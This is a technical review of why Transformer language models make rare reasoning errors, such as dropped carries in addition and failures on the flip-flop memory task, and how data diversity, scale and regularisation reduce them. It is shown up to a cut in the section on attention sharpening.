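# Data diversity, scale and regularisation as partial remedies for reasoning errors in Transformers

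## What these errors are and how they are measured

Most large language models are Transformers, a neural-network design introduced in 2017. Given only examples, a Transformer can learn the rule behind a task such as adding two numbers or copying a passage. Often the learned rule is slightly wrong, so the network gives correct results on nearly every input but fails on some that look no harder than the others.

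Addition is a simple example of the problem. In *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023) gave sums to GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. It added 84,935,834 and 23,572,898 correctly. For 9,991,999,919,909,993 plus 6,109,199,190,990,097, it returned 16,101,199,100,890,090, but the correct total is 16,101,199,110,900,090. Three of the seventeen digits are wrong, and forgetting to carry in two places when adding on paper gives exactly the same answer. On another pair of 16-digit numbers, GPT-4's total was too small by 4.

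Liu and colleagues found these examples by searching for sums that GPT-4 got wrong, and last confirmed the fault on 8 May 2023. They could not rule out that a different prompt would have produced reliable addition, and concluded only that GPT-4's addition was not robust. Because they selected a small number of failures, the examples cannot show how often the model failed, or why.

A systematic test gives a better measure of how often these errors occur. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 100 random sums at every length from 1 to 100 digits, asking for just the answer. In every model that could not run code, accuracy dropped well below 100% as the numbers grew. Two faults explained most of the errors (92.4% of them for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 62.9% for GPT-5). Either the model misaligned the digits of the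 two numbers, or it carried wrongly at a column that sums to 9 or 10. GPT-4's two lost carries of 2023 were both at columns that sum to 10. A version of Gemini that could run code did far better, and its remaining errors came from not using the tool or miscopying its result. Stronger models have since replaced all of these, so the figures describe a type of error but don't give today's error rate.

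### Closed-domain and open-domain hallucination

An addition problem contains all the information needed to answer it. A wrong total is therefore a closed-domain hallucination, meaning an output that contradicts the information in the model's own input, regardless of what is true in the world. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) applies the term to a related error, in which a model told to use only a given text adds details that the text does not contain. Other researchers use the terms "intrinsic" hallucination or "context inconsistency". Brunello (2026), in *Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, illustrates context inconsistency with a model that reads that the Eiffel Tower is 330 metres (1,083 feet) tall and then gives its height as 1,083 metres. Brunello also finds that the field has no agreed quantitative definition of hallucination, but this hardly matters for addition, because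 each sum has one correct total.

False statements about the world, or open-domain hallucinations, have other causes. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace them partly to missing facts. For example, if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. They also blame tests that give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, which rewards guessing.

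Neither cause explains an arithmetic error. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) gives a statistical argument that some open-domain errors are unavoidable. It finds no clear such argument for closed-domain errors, since one can check an output against the source text and discard it if it fails, so better training might remove these errors.

The boundary is blurred in practice. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) describe a question about whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking. The prompt rules that out, because the car has to get there too, but the models follow the association between short distances and walking because it is so common in text. This is a closed-domain error caused by word frequencies. Experiments on artificial strings of symbols avoid the confusion, because a network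 trained only on such strings has no everyday associations. Most of the evidence on the three remedies comes from such experiments.

### How a Transformer handles its input

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-5's tokenizer splits a long number into groups of three digits from the left, so a 16-digit number becomes five three-digit tokens and one single-digit token. This grouping affects the errors, as Bie and colleagues found that GPT-5 was more accurate on numbers whose length is a multiple of three.

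Given the tokens $x_1, \dots, x_t$, the model computes a probability for every possible next token $x_{t+1}$. It emits one, appends it to the sequence and repeats. It therefore writes an answer from left to right, whereas a person adding on paper starts at the right. This order makes the first digit difficult. For example, 49,999 + 50,000 begins with a 9 but 49,999 + 50,001 begins with a 1, so a model that writes only the answer has to take the last digits of the numbers being added into account before it writes anything.

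Attention is the operation that brings information from one position to another. Inside the network each token has a vector, a list of numbers that represents it. From this vector the network computes three more: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. To update position $t$, it scores the query of that position against the key of every position up to $t$, and takes a weighted average of the values:

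$$
o_t=\sum_{s=1}^{t}\alpha_{t,s}\,v_s,\qquad
\alpha_{t,s}=\frac{\exp\left(q_t\cdot k_s/\sqrt{d}\right)}{\sum_{r=1}^{t}\exp\left(q_t\cdot k_r/\sqrt{d}\right)}
$$

Here $d$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors. The fraction on the right is the softmax function, which turns any set of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. A Transformer computes several such averages in parallel, using attention heads, and stacks the result in layers. To fetch one item exactly, a head would need a weight of 1 on that item and 0 on all the others. Softmax can approach these weights but never reach them. An approximation is usually enough, since the right token only has to score higher than the wrong ones.

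Reordering the earlier tokens, along with their keys and values, does not change the average $o_t$. Transformers therefore usually need a positional encoding, which gives the network each token's position in the sequence. Some designs learn a separate vector for each position, and others use a fixed formula. Either way, an input longer than any in training has positions, or distances between positions, that the network has never processed.

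Recurrent networks, the older design, need no such device. They read a sequence one token at a time and update a memory of fixed size, $h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t)$, with the same function $f$ at every step. The best-known type is the LSTM (long short-term memory). A recurrent network can use earlier tokens only through what its memory has kept, while a Transformer can access all of them directly but must select the right one each time.

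Liu and colleagues use the term attention glitch for a sporadic failure of a trained attention-based network to retrieve exactly the item it should. They study glitches with the flip-flop task, in which a network reads a sequence and must return the last bit it was instructed to store. They suspect that glitches cause some of the closed-domain hallucinations of ordinary language models, but this hypothesis is hard to test. Finding a piece of information inside a network is not enough to show how the network uses it. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) could read the carries of an addition from the internal values of a model with 7 billion parameters, but altering those values to flip a carry changed the answer in the predicted way in at most 12.5% of cases.

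### Finding rare errors

Developers of machine learning systems typically fit a network on one part of their data and test it on another, because a network could do perfectly on the first part by memorising it (Hanada, 2026, *Deep Learning for Physicists*). Both parts usually come from the same source, so the test is in-distribution, meaning that its examples are drawn with the same probabilities as the training examples. An out-of-distribution test uses examples drawn with different probabilities.

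A test can differ from the training data in the length of its inputs or in how often it includes rare cases, and both matter for reasoning errors. Length generalisation is correct performance on inputs longer than any seen in training. A network trained on sums of up to 8 digits, its training length, shows it by correctly adding 16-digit numbers. Rare cases can occur at any length. Two random digits add up to 9 one time in ten, so a run of six such columns occurs at any given place in about one sum in a million. A carry entering that run has to pass through all six columns. Such sums are not excluded from the training data, but they hardly ever appear there or in a test set drawn the same way.

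A high average can hide a serious fault. A network that fails on every sum with a six-column ripple would still score above 99.99% on random 16-digit sums. Even after $n$ independent trials without an error, the true error rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, at 95% confidence. Nearly all the Transformers that Liu and colleagues trained made no errors on 26,508 in-distribution predictions, which is still compatible with a true error rate of one in 9,000. Liu and colleagues had to build test sets of more than 300,000 predictions each, in which the rare sequences were common, to see the failures. They also count any score below 100% as a failure, partly because small errors compound when a larger computation relies on the same operation many times.

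Averages mislead in current models too. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The best five answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged only 85.8% when they had to be right on repeated tries and on close variants of a question. Questions about images produced 73% of the wrong answers, so the result has little bearing on long chains of symbols.

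Accuracy also doesn't show whether a model has learned the general rule or a shortcut that merely fits the training data. *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?* (2025) tests for properties that real addition must have, such as giving the same sum when the two numbers are swapped. The results suggest that language models rely more on patterns tied to particular tokens than on an abstract rule.

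Chance in training also makes these errors harder to measure. Training starts from random weights and takes the examples in a random order, and a number called the seed fixes both. Two networks with the same design and the same source of data, but different seeds, can both pass the in-distribution test and still differ widely on rare inputs. Liu and colleagues saw this repeatedly, and the error rate even jumped up and down within a single training run. When they varied the starting weights and the data order separately, each made a difference. They therefore trained their standard model 500 times and every variant at least 25 times. If an experimenter trains only one network with a remedy and one without, any difference between the two may be due to the seeds alone.

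### Three remedies that keep the architecture

The first remedy is data diversity, which is how widely the training examples cover the lengths, distances and patterns that a task can present. This is different from the amount of data. If a pattern has probability $p$ and the training set contains $N$ examples, the pattern appears about $pN$ times. A one-in-a-million pattern appears about ten times in ten million examples and about a hundred times in a hundred million, but it remains a millionth of the training data. Raising its share to 1% would give about 100,000 occurrences in the original ten million. For sums longer than the training length, $p$ is zero, so increasing $N$ adds none.

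Scale, the second remedy, can mean more parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), more training examples from the same distribution, or more training steps, which can reuse the same examples. Liu and colleagues varied all three independently. Comparisons between commercial models cannot separate the effects of the three, because companies change many things from one model to the next. Bie and colleagues report that bigger models generally add better but still make significant numbers of mistakes on long sums. It is hard to tell from this finding which kind of growth helped.

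Regularisation is any change to training that steers a model towards simpler or more robust solutions without changing the task. Dropout sets randomly chosen internal values to zero during training, so the network cannot depend on any one of them. Weight decay shrinks all the weights slightly at each training step. Attention sharpening, which is less common, adds a penalty that pushes each attention head to concentrate on few positions.

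Developers normally use dropout and weight decay to reduce overfitting, where a network does well on its training data but worse on new data from the same source. The Transformers of Liu and colleagues had no such gap, since nearly all were already perfect on new in-distribution data. Success against overfitting is therefore weak evidence that regularisation will prevent errors on longer or rarer inputs, and only tests on such inputs can show whether it does.

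## Remembering one bit: the flip-flop experiment and why attention fails at it

A flip-flop is a circuit that stores one bit, a 0 or a 1, until a new signal overwrites it. The flip-flop task of Liu and colleagues requires a network to do the same. A flip-flop string uses five symbols: the instructions w (write), r (read) and i (ignore), and the bits 0 and 1. Instructions and bits alternate. The first instruction is always w and the last is always r. The bit after an r must equal the bit after the most recent w, and the bits after an i serve only as distractors.

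The string w 1 i 0 r 1 w 0 i 1 i 1 r 0 obeys this rule. Its seven pairs affect the stored bit as follows:

| Pair | w 1 | i 0 | r 1 | w 0 | i 1 | i 1 | r 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored bit afterwards | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A network that copied the last bit before each read would get both reads wrong. One that always returned the first bit written would get the first read right and the second wrong.

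The bits after w and i are coin flips, so no network can predict them. Liu and colleagues therefore trained and scored their networks only on the bits after r, where guessing is right half the time. In a smaller set of runs, they trained networks to predict every symbol, as ordinary language models do, and saw the same failures.

The notation FFL(T, **p**) describes a distribution over such strings. T is the number of symbols, and **p** contains the probabilities of the three instructions, $p_w$, $p_r$ and $p_i$. Instructions are drawn independently, except for the first and last, which are fixed. Nearly all the experiments use T = 512 and make writes and reads equally likely, so the notation only needs to give $p_i$. For example, FFL(0.8) means 80% ignores, 10% writes and 10% reads.

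### Why one bit of memory matters

Addition on paper contains a flip-flop in which the carry is the stored bit. If the two digits in a column sum to 10 or more, the column writes a 1, because it sends a carry to the left whether or not it receives one from the right. If they sum to 8 or less, it writes a 0, because it never sends a carry. If they sum to 9, the column is an ignore, because it passes on whatever carry it receives. When six columns in a row sum to 9, the carry bit has to be preserved through six ignores.

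The flip-flop is also a basic building block of finite-state machines, devices that have a limited number of internal states and move between them as they read symbols. Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes proved in 1965 that one can build every such machine from flip-flops and reversible machines, in which no step loses information. A clock hand that advances one hour at a time is reversible. Checking whether a string has an even number of 1s needs a reversible part, but flip-flops alone are enough to match brackets up to a fixed depth.

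A Transformer that sometimes loses a single bit will make errors in any computation that relies on remembering one. Even with perfect flip-flops, which are components of many algorithms, a network would still have to learn how to connect them.

### Perfect on ordinary strings, unreliable on rare ones

The baseline in these experiments is a Transformer with 6 layers, 8 attention heads per layer and 19 million parameters. Liu and colleagues trained it on FFL(0.8) for 10,000 steps of 16 new strings each, about 82 million symbols in all. They repeated this with 500 seeds, and later used these runs as the standard for judging the three remedies. They used three test sets:

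| Test set | Strings | Reads | Average writes per string |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution, FFL(0.8) | 1,000 | 26,508 | 26 |
| Sparse, FFL(0.98) | 100,000 | 353,875 | 3.5 |
| Dense, FFL(0.1) | 3,000 | 345,781 | 115 |

These tests measure performance on strings that the training source could produce but almost never does. They do not measure length generalisation, because all the strings have 512 symbols. The sparse strings are unusual because the last write is often far back. About one in 38,000 stretches of 100 instructions contains no write with FFL(0.8), compared with more than a third with FFL(0.98). In the dense strings, the last write is usually only two or three instructions back, but there are more than four times as many writes as in training.

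The baseline made no errors on the in-distribution set but made some on both of the others. Its error on sparse strings varied between seeds and within single runs, while its in-distribution error stayed flat. A developer therefore can't use an ordinary test set to choose the best seed or the best time to stop training. The errors occurred at many different distances between write and read.

Liu and colleagues trained a one-layer LSTM with 133,000 parameters for 500 steps, on a twentieth of the Transformer's training data. It made no errors on either set of rare strings in any of 100 runs. Larger LSTMs did equally well in smaller experiments. The training data evidently contained enough information to learn the rule, so the Transformer's errors must come from the way it learns from those data.

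The task suits a recurrent network, which has to replace the bit in its memory after a w and keep it at every other step. Holding a bit for 200 steps therefore means repeating an operation that the network performed constantly during training. A Transformer instead has to find the position of the most recent write again at every read.

Recurrence does not guarantee success, though. Liu and colleagues allow that recurrent networks may fail at extremely long distances, and even 100 perfect runs are compatible with failure in up to 3% of seeds. *The UNDO Flip-Flop* (2026) reports results for Mamba 2, a newer design that also carries a fixed-size memory forward. With one layer, it scored 100% in-distribution but 96.25% out of distribution, and 99.05% with two layers. These figures show that a model with a fixed-size memory can also make rare errors, but not that Mamba 2 is worse than an LSTM,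 because the training set-ups differed.

The Transformer's errors must come from how attention selects a position, because they can't be explained by a network that uses only the last few dozen symbols. Such a network would have to guess on most sparse strings, where the write is often hundreds of symbols back. The trained Transformers got most of those reads right, and they also failed on dense strings, where the write is close by.

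### Attention that spreads too thin

The small weights that softmax leaves on the wrong positions add up. Suppose that the right position scores $g$ higher than each of the other $T-1$ positions, which all have the same score. Its weight is then

$$
\alpha=\frac{1}{1+(T-1)\,e^{-g}}
$$

With a gap of $g=8$, the weight is about 0.85 at T = 512 but only 0.27 at T = 8,192. No score has changed, but the right position now has sixteen times as many competitors. This effect is called dilution. Solving the equation for $g$ gives the gap that a chosen weight requires:

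$$
g=\ln(T-1)+\ln\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}
$$

An attention weight of 0.99 on one token requires a score gap of 10.8 at sequence length T = 512 and 13.6 at T = 8,192. Each doubling of the length adds about 0.7 to the required gap.

A trained network has fixed weights, so it cannot widen the gap indefinitely. Liu and colleagues formalise this limit. If the vectors inside the network have length at most 1, and $\sigma$ is the most that the query and key matrices together can stretch a vector, then every score lies between $-\sigma$ and $\sigma$, and the gap is at most $2\sigma$. Once the sequence length $T$ reaches the order of $e^{2\sigma}$, a substantial share of the weight must fall on the wrong positions. For a maximum gap of 8, the right position's share of the weight falls to half at a length of about 3,000.

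Since the required gap grows like $\ln T$, one remedy is length-dependent attention scaling, which multiplies all the scores by a factor that grows at the same rate. *PaTH Attention* (2025), which proposes a new positional encoding, proves that for any length $n$, a two-layer network with this encoding can do the flip-flop task on all inputs up to length $n$ with an accuracy above $1-1/n^{100}$. The proof assumes that the scores grow roughly as $\log n$, the same rate as the gap, and that the network's numbers have on the order of $\log n$ bits.

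Scaling the attention scores helps only where the right position already has the highest score. If a wrong position has the highest score, a larger factor gives it even more weight. Liu and colleagues multiplied the scores by various constants, and the errors remained and mostly became more frequent. Their constants did not grow with length, so the experiment did not test length-dependent scaling.

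A low weight also does not always lead to a wrong answer. Suppose a head represents a stored 1 as +1, a stored 0 as −1 and every ignored symbol as 0. If the correct write stores a 1 and gets a weight of 0.27, with the rest going to ignored symbols, the head outputs +0.27. This is weaker than +1 but still positive, and later layers can rescale it. Liu and colleagues found trained networks that gave a wrong symbol more weight than the right one and still returned the correct bit.

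The harmful competitors for attention are older writes that stored the opposite bit. A head that ignores everything except writes, and scores the latest write 3 above each earlier one, returns the wrong bit only if the earlier writes that disagree with the latest outnumber those that agree by more than $e^3$, or about 20. For a read that comes after all the writes in its string, this happens about once in 100,000 times with 26 writes, as in an average training string, and about once in 40 with 115 writes, as in an average dense string. This head is much simpler than a real network, but it shows how a flaw can be nearly invisible in training and common on the dense test.

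Length cannot have caused the dilution here, because training and test strings were equally long. Liu and colleagues think the larger number of writes may cause the errors on dense strings. Dilution explains much less about the errors on sparse strings, which contain hardly any competing writes.

### Attention that settles on the wrong position

Hard attention, which gives all the weight to the position with the highest score, would remove dilution but not the errors, because the highest score can be in the wrong place. The writes in a string differ only in the bit they store and their position, so the scores have to depend on position to favour the latest write. That write must score higher than both the earlier writes and any later symbols that are not writes.

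Liu and colleagues show how delicate this balance is in a network with one layer and one head. They use a simpler form of the task, in which each symbol is "write 0", "write 1" or "do nothing", and a positional encoding that is just the position number divided by a constant. The score that position $t$ gives to an earlier position $j$ then has the form

$$
s(t,j)=a(x_t,x_j)+b(x_t)\,j+c(x_j)\,t+d\,t\,j
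$$

The terms $a$, $b$ and $c$ depend only on the symbols $x_t$ and $x_j$ at the two positions, and $d$ is a number that the network's weights determine. On long strings the last term dominates, and two strings of length T show what value $d$ must have:

- The first string has one write at the start, followed by nothing but "do nothing". The last position should attend to position 1, whose score grows in proportion to T. But the last position's score for itself contains $d\,T^2$, so if $d$ is positive, it eventually attends to itself.
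- The second string has a write at the start and another just before the end. The last position should attend to the later write, whose score contains about $d\,T^2$. If $d$ is negative, the first write eventually wins.

A network that works at every length therefore needs $d$ to be exactly zero. Nothing in training forces this, because a small enough $d$ does no harm at the training length. If $d$ is a thousandth the size of the relevant linear terms, the network starts to fail at a length of around a thousand.

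One of their trained networks failed in a way that fits this analysis. The training strings had 500 symbols, half of them writes. The 834-symbol test string consisted of a write, 32 do-nothing symbols, a second write and 800 more do-nothing symbols. Positions soon after the second write attended to it correctly. Attention drifted at later positions, and the last ones attended entirely to recent symbols that carry no information about the stored bit. Liu and colleagues suggest that the positional encoding may be responsible. But the test string also had far fewer writes for its length than any training string, so length may not be the only cause.

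The proof covers only this encoding and a single layer, and it does not show that training reaches such solutions. Most language models use other encodings. Even so, the problem is general, because a single score has to express both a symbol's identity and its position. *TRA* (2025) proposes an attention mechanism based on the hypothesis that this conflict causes failures of length generalisation, and uses the flip-flop task as one of its tests.

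Liu and colleagues also found networks that concentrated all their attention on an early write and missed a later one. They suspect this happens because early positions are visible from more places in the string, which gives them more influence during training.

### Why the latest write is harder to find than the first

A preference for early positions also appears in theoretical work on what Transformers can compute. Computers store numbers with a fixed number of bits, so a very small attention weight rounds to zero. Li and Cotterell (2025), in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models*, worked out exactly what a Transformer with softmax attention and no positional encoding can recognise under this condition. Such a network can only check whether something occurred at an earlier position, and combine and nest such checks with "and", "or" and "not".

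In terms of finite-state machines, the same limit means that the network can imitate only machines that never return to a state they have left. A flip-flop doesn't meet this condition, because its bit can go from 0 to 1 and back to 0.

Jerad, Svete and colleagues (2025) connected this result to hard attention in *Unique Hard Attention*. When several positions tie for the highest score, hard attention can select either the leftmost or the rightmost. Rightmost hard attention could find the most recent write directly. But they proved that leftmost hard attention is weaker, and that it has exactly the power Li and Cotterell had found for softmax attention. They suggest that this is why Transformers struggle with the flip-flop task.

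The difference arises because each position in a language model can use only the symbols before it. The information available at a write can therefore show whether it is the first write, but not whether it is the latest, since that depends on later symbols. The position where the bit is read has access to all the writes, but without positional encodings it has no direct information about their order.

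Li and Cotterell tested this asymmetry by training five-layer Transformers on strings of up to 40 symbols and evaluating them on strings of 41 to 500. One task was to decide whether a string ends with the letter b, which amounts to a flip-flop in which every symbol is a write. The best of 15 runs scored 64.8%. On the mirror-image task, deciding whether a string begins with b, the best run scored 100% and the average was 99.4%. LSTMs scored 100% on both tasks in every run. The theory correctly predicted which tasks Transformers would fail, but rounding, the obstacle it identifies, did not directly cause the failure. The networks failed at lengths well below the point where attention can no longer cover every position without some weights rounding to zero.

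All this seems to contradict another result in the flip-flop paper. Liu and colleagues proved that a Transformer with two layers and one head per layer can do the task. In their construction, the first layer marks each w and the bit that follows it. In the second layer, a reading position gives position $j$ the score

$$
s_j=c\left(m_j+\frac{j}{T}\right)
$$

where $m_j$ is 1 for marked positions and 0 for all others. The mark is worth as much as the full length of the string, so even a very old write outscores a recent ignored bit. Among the marked positions, the latest has the highest score. The factor $c$ is of the order of $T\ln T$, which puts the winner ahead of its closest rival by a multiple of $\ln T$, enough to overcome dilution.

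The construction works only if T is fixed in advance. On a string twice as long, the same network would give an ignored bit at the end a score of $2c$ and a write at the start a score of only about $c$, so it would attend to the wrong bit. The construction also needs positional encodings, which the theory leaves out, and its precision must grow with T to distinguish $j/T$ from $(j+1)/T$. The two results are therefore compatible. For any given length, some two-layer Transformer does the task perfectly up to that length, but no single Transformer with fixed precision and no positional encoding does it at every length.

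Positional encodings might change this in practice, but how much the common ones add to a Transformer's power is still an open question. Jerad and colleagues point out that encodings such as ALiBi, which lowers a position's score in proportion to its distance, favour recent symbols and so come closer to rightmost attention. In *Characterizing the Expressivity of Local Attention in Transformers*, Li and Cotterell (2026) found that networks could learn to recognise strings ending with a given letter once some heads were restricted to the immediately preceding symbol. Sinusoidal and rotary encodings, two of the most common, did not make up for the absence of such heads and often made results worse. Li and Cotterell did not test the flip-flop task. These heads would probably not be enough for it, because any number of ignored bits can separate a read from its write.

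Changing the attention mechanism can solve the problem. In *First Passage Attention*, Yuxuan Liu (2026) proposes a mechanism that lets later symbols reduce the weight of earlier ones. Small networks with this mechanism solved the flip-flop task with every seed. Liu also used a stack task, in which later symbols cancel the newest items and leave older ones in place. A single attention layer with the new mechanism learned the stack task with 14 of 15 seeds, while a single softmax layer with rotary encodings learned it with none. These results support the view that the difficulty lies in discarding outdated symbols. Softmax networks with four layers did learn a similar task, so depth can also help.

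These theorems establish what a network can represent, but not what training will find. They show that no plain Transformer can solve the task at all lengths, so training one on short strings cannot produce such a solution. They do not explain the errors of the baseline, which had positional encodings and was tested on strings of the same length as its training strings. At that length a perfect solution exists, and it needs far fewer than 19 million parameters. Training did not find it because many imperfect solutions also give the right answer on practically every training string.

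### Do the same errors occur in language models?

Liu and colleagues suspect that attention glitches cause some closed-domain hallucinations. This suspicion rests on their hypothesis that large language models contain internal components that work like flip-flops, and that these components are imperfect because the training text does not cover enough cases. The hypothesis is hard to state precisely, because nobody knows in advance which part of a large model counts as a component or exactly what it should retrieve.

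As a first check, they translated the task into English. A write became "Alice turns the light on" or "Alice turns the light off", and an ignore became a sentence in which Bob eats a banana or an apple. The model had to complete "The light is turned". They tested five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-NeoX-20B, which has 20 billion parameters. They gave each model a short worked example, then measured its accuracy on 500 sequences of each length. Larger models generally did better, but all five got worse as the sequences grew longer.

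This is what the hypothesis predicts, but it is weak evidence. The models had to infer the task from one example, and some may have inferred it wrongly. Nobody can say how unusual such text is compared with their training data, so the flip-flop experiment's central distinction between ordinary and rare inputs cannot be applied here. An informal test of GPT-4 in May 2023 shows the difficulty. Liu and colleagues explained the rules of the flip-flop game to it, and it answered correctly on sequences of up to 400 symbols. On an input of 1,000 symbols, it interpreted w as "white" and i as "ink", and described a drawing machine. It had lost track of the instructions, which is a different failure from retrieving the wrong bit.

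Later experiments come closer to the flip-flop task. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, gave language models a stream of updates to 46 categories, such as "visual art" or "landform", and asked for the latest value of each. This is a flip-flop with many memories and hundreds of possible values instead of two. Accuracy fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of updates, and the typical error was to return a value that a later update had replaced. Accuracy also fell when they held the input length constant, so the cause was competition between values and not length alone. Telling the models to forget the earlier values barely helped.

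Dilution could produce such a line. If $m$ outdated values each score $g$ below the latest one, the latest keeps more than half of the attention weight only when $g > \ln m$. If $g$ varies across questions and is spread evenly over a range, the share of questions that meet this condition falls linearly with $\ln m$ within that range. Other explanations could produce the same line.

Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, extended the test to 39 models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5. They used the same streams of updates to ask about the first value in each category and about the latest. With 3 values per category, average accuracy was 94% on both questions. With 300 values, it was 25% for the first value and 3% for the latest. All 39 models did better on first values than on latest ones, as the theory of leftmost attention would suggest. Of the errors on latest values,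 56% were outdated values from the right category, and only 0.2% were values that did not appear in the text. An outdated value contradicts the input, so these errors are closed-domain hallucinations.

Two of their findings fit the hypothesis less well. First, some models hardly showed the weakness. On a summary score out of about 188, Claude 4.5 Opus reached 178 for first values and 170 for latest ones, whereas OpenAI's o1 reached 186 and 22. If both are Transformers, as is likely, attention alone does not determine the outcome, and training or the use of written-out reasoning must also matter. Second, with 200 or more values per category, a model tended to get either more than 85% of a session's answers right or fewer than 5%. Rare independent errors would be spread evenly across sessions, so this pattern suggests that the model sometimes uses the wrong method for a whole session.

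The two studies also disagree about scale. Wang and Sun found that models with more parameters resisted outdated values better, while Chattaraj and Raj found almost no relation between size and accuracy on latest values. Chattaraj and Raj tested more models that use only part of their parameters for each token, which makes size a poorer measure of capacity. Both studies measured only the models' answers, so they cannot show whether an outdated value came from an attention head that selected the wrong position or from later layers that failed to use the right value when it was available.

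## Three remedies compared on the flip-flop task

Liu and colleagues tried all three remedies on the flip-flop task, so their results can be compared directly. They trained 10,625 Transformers, most for about ten minutes each on a single graphics processor. With at least 25 runs per setting, they could have tested at most about 400 variants. The comparison uses the sparse and dense test sets.

The repeated runs guard against a lucky seed, but the best-scoring of the 400 variants probably still owes part of its lead to chance. Small differences between variants therefore mean little, but the main effects are tenfold or hundredfold.

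### Training on the rare strings

Data diversity worked best by a wide margin. Liu and colleagues trained the baseline network on an equal mixture of three distributions, including the two used for the sparse and dense tests. Errors fell sharply on all three, and the researchers found none in 6 of 25 runs.

The paper's main text gives the mixture as FFL(0.9), FFL(0.98) and FFL(0.1), but the appendix has FFL(0.8) in place of FFL(0.9). This makes little difference to the result, because both versions contain FFL(0.98) and FFL(0.1), which supply nearly all the rare cases.

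A short calculation shows why the mixture helps so much. Under FFL(0.8), one instruction in ten is a write, so the chance that 100 instructions in a row contain no write is $0.9^{100}$, or about 0.00003. Under FFL(0.98), one in a hundred is a write, and the chance is $0.99^{100}$, or about 0.37. The standard training run has 160,000 strings of 256 instructions each. From these figures follow the expected numbers of rare cases in training:

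| Training data | Reads with no write in the previous 100 instructions | Reads with no write in the previous 200 instructions | Strings with at least 100 writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FFL(0.8), standard run | 70 | 0.0007 | practically 0 |
| FFL(0.8), ten times the data | 700 | 0.007 | practically 0 |
| Mixture, standard run | 50,000 | 11,000 | 52,000 |

The baseline's training data therefore contained about 70 reads, out of more than 4 million, that followed a gap of 100 instructions. It almost certainly contained none that followed a gap of 200, yet about 6% of the reads in the sparse test do. Liu and colleagues would have needed about 1,400 times as much data from FFL(0.8) to expect even one such read in training. The mixture supplied thousands of them without lengthening the training run.

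Of the 25 runs on the mixture, 19 still made errors, whereas the small LSTM succeeded in all of its 100 runs. Liu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that only recurrence and training on such data "work perfectly". With 25 runs, the true share of error-free networks trained on the mixture could be anything from about 9% to 45%. Longer training reduced the number of especially bad runs.

Even the six clean runs may have a small error rate. No errors in about 350,000 reads means, at 95% confidence, that the true rate is below roughly 1 in 100,000. At that rate, a computation that retrieves a stored bit 100,000 times would more likely than not make at least one error. The bound assumes that the reads are independent, but the dense test's reads come from only 3,000 strings. A network that failed on one dense string in 2,000 would pass the test about a fifth of the time.

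The mixture also changes what the tests measure. Once a network has trained on FFL(0.98) and FFL(0.1), the sparse and dense tests are in-distribution, so a good score shows that it can handle the kinds of string it was trained on, not that it can extrapolate to others. Liu and colleagues present the mixture as a way to remove the need for extrapolation.

Other strings remain rare even in the mixture, such as one with 100 writes in its first half and none in its second. To read the bit at the end, a network must ignore many outdated writes and look back across a long gap. Each difficulty is common in the mixture, but the two almost never occur together, because each training string has the same write probability throughout. Liu and colleagues tested the networks only on the distributions in the mixture, so nobody knows how they would do on such a string.

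When rare cases make up a good part of the data, an ordinary test set also contains them, so a developer can still identify and discard the seeds that fail.

### More data, more steps and larger networks

Liu and colleagues tested scale in three ways. They trained on 3 or 10 times as much fresh data from FFL(0.8), they trained for 3 or 10 times as many steps on the same data, and they varied the network's size. The benefits were orders of magnitude smaller than those of the mixture.

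More data and more steps both reduced errors on sparse strings but increased them on dense ones. The calculation above explains part of this. A dataset ten times larger contains ten times as many gaps of 100 instructions, so the network trains on more moderately sparse cases. It still contains no strings with 100 writes, so there is no reason to expect improvement on the dense test.

However, coverage cannot explain everything, because repeating the same data also helped on sparse strings without adding new gaps. A lack of dense strings also does not explain why the dense results got worse instead of staying the same. Longer training may fit the attention scores more closely to strings with about 26 writes and less closely to strings with 115, but Liu and colleagues did not test this.

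Rare errors may not fade as training continues, because the model improved steadily on sparse strings while getting worse on dense ones. A developer who tracked only one kind of string would have missed this trade-off.

"Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling" tested every combination of four depths (2 to 8 layers), four widths (128 to 1,024 values per token) and four numbers of heads (2 to 16), plus a few larger networks. The paper lists size among the things that help, but its detailed results show no consistent relationship between errors and depth, width or number of heads. Some of the two-layer networks failed to learn even the ordinary strings, although two layers are enough in theory. Among networks with more than two layers, neither small nor large ones had a clear advantage.

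The small LSTM outperformed Transformers with up to 101 million parameters, so lack of capacity is unlikely to be the cause of the errors. These Transformers were much smaller than commercial language models, but the flip-flop rule is so simple that extra parameters would help little. Size could matter more on a task with many rules to learn.

### Dropout and attention sharpening

Regularisation had larger but more uneven effects than scale. The best standard method was 50% dropout on the embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens when they enter the network. This cut errors on sparse strings by a factor of about 100. No setting of weight decay, or of dropout elsewhere in the network, did as well on those strings.

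Attention sharpening is aimed more directly at the problem. It adds a second term to the quantity that training minimises:

$$
L=L_{\text{task}}+\lambda\,\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}H\!\left(\alpha^{(m)}\right),\qquad H(\alpha)=-\sum_{s}\alpha_s\ln\alpha_s
$$

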